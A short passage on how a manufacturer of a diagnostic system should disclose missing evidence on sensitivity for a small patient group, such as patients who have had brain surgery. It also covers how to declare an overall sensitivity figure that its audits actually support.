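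The remaining option is to state the gap in the instructions and monitoring reports: "We have too few labeled cases to estimate sensitivity in patients who have had brain surgery." This is reasonable for a small group if hospitals can take the uncertainty into account and no rule or condition of sale requires the missing evidence. A manufacturer should not use such a statement to excuse claiming an overall sensitivity that its audits don't support. If the audits can show only that overall sensitivity is at least 85%, the manufacturer should declare 85% instead of 90%, or pay for enough labels to justify the higher number.
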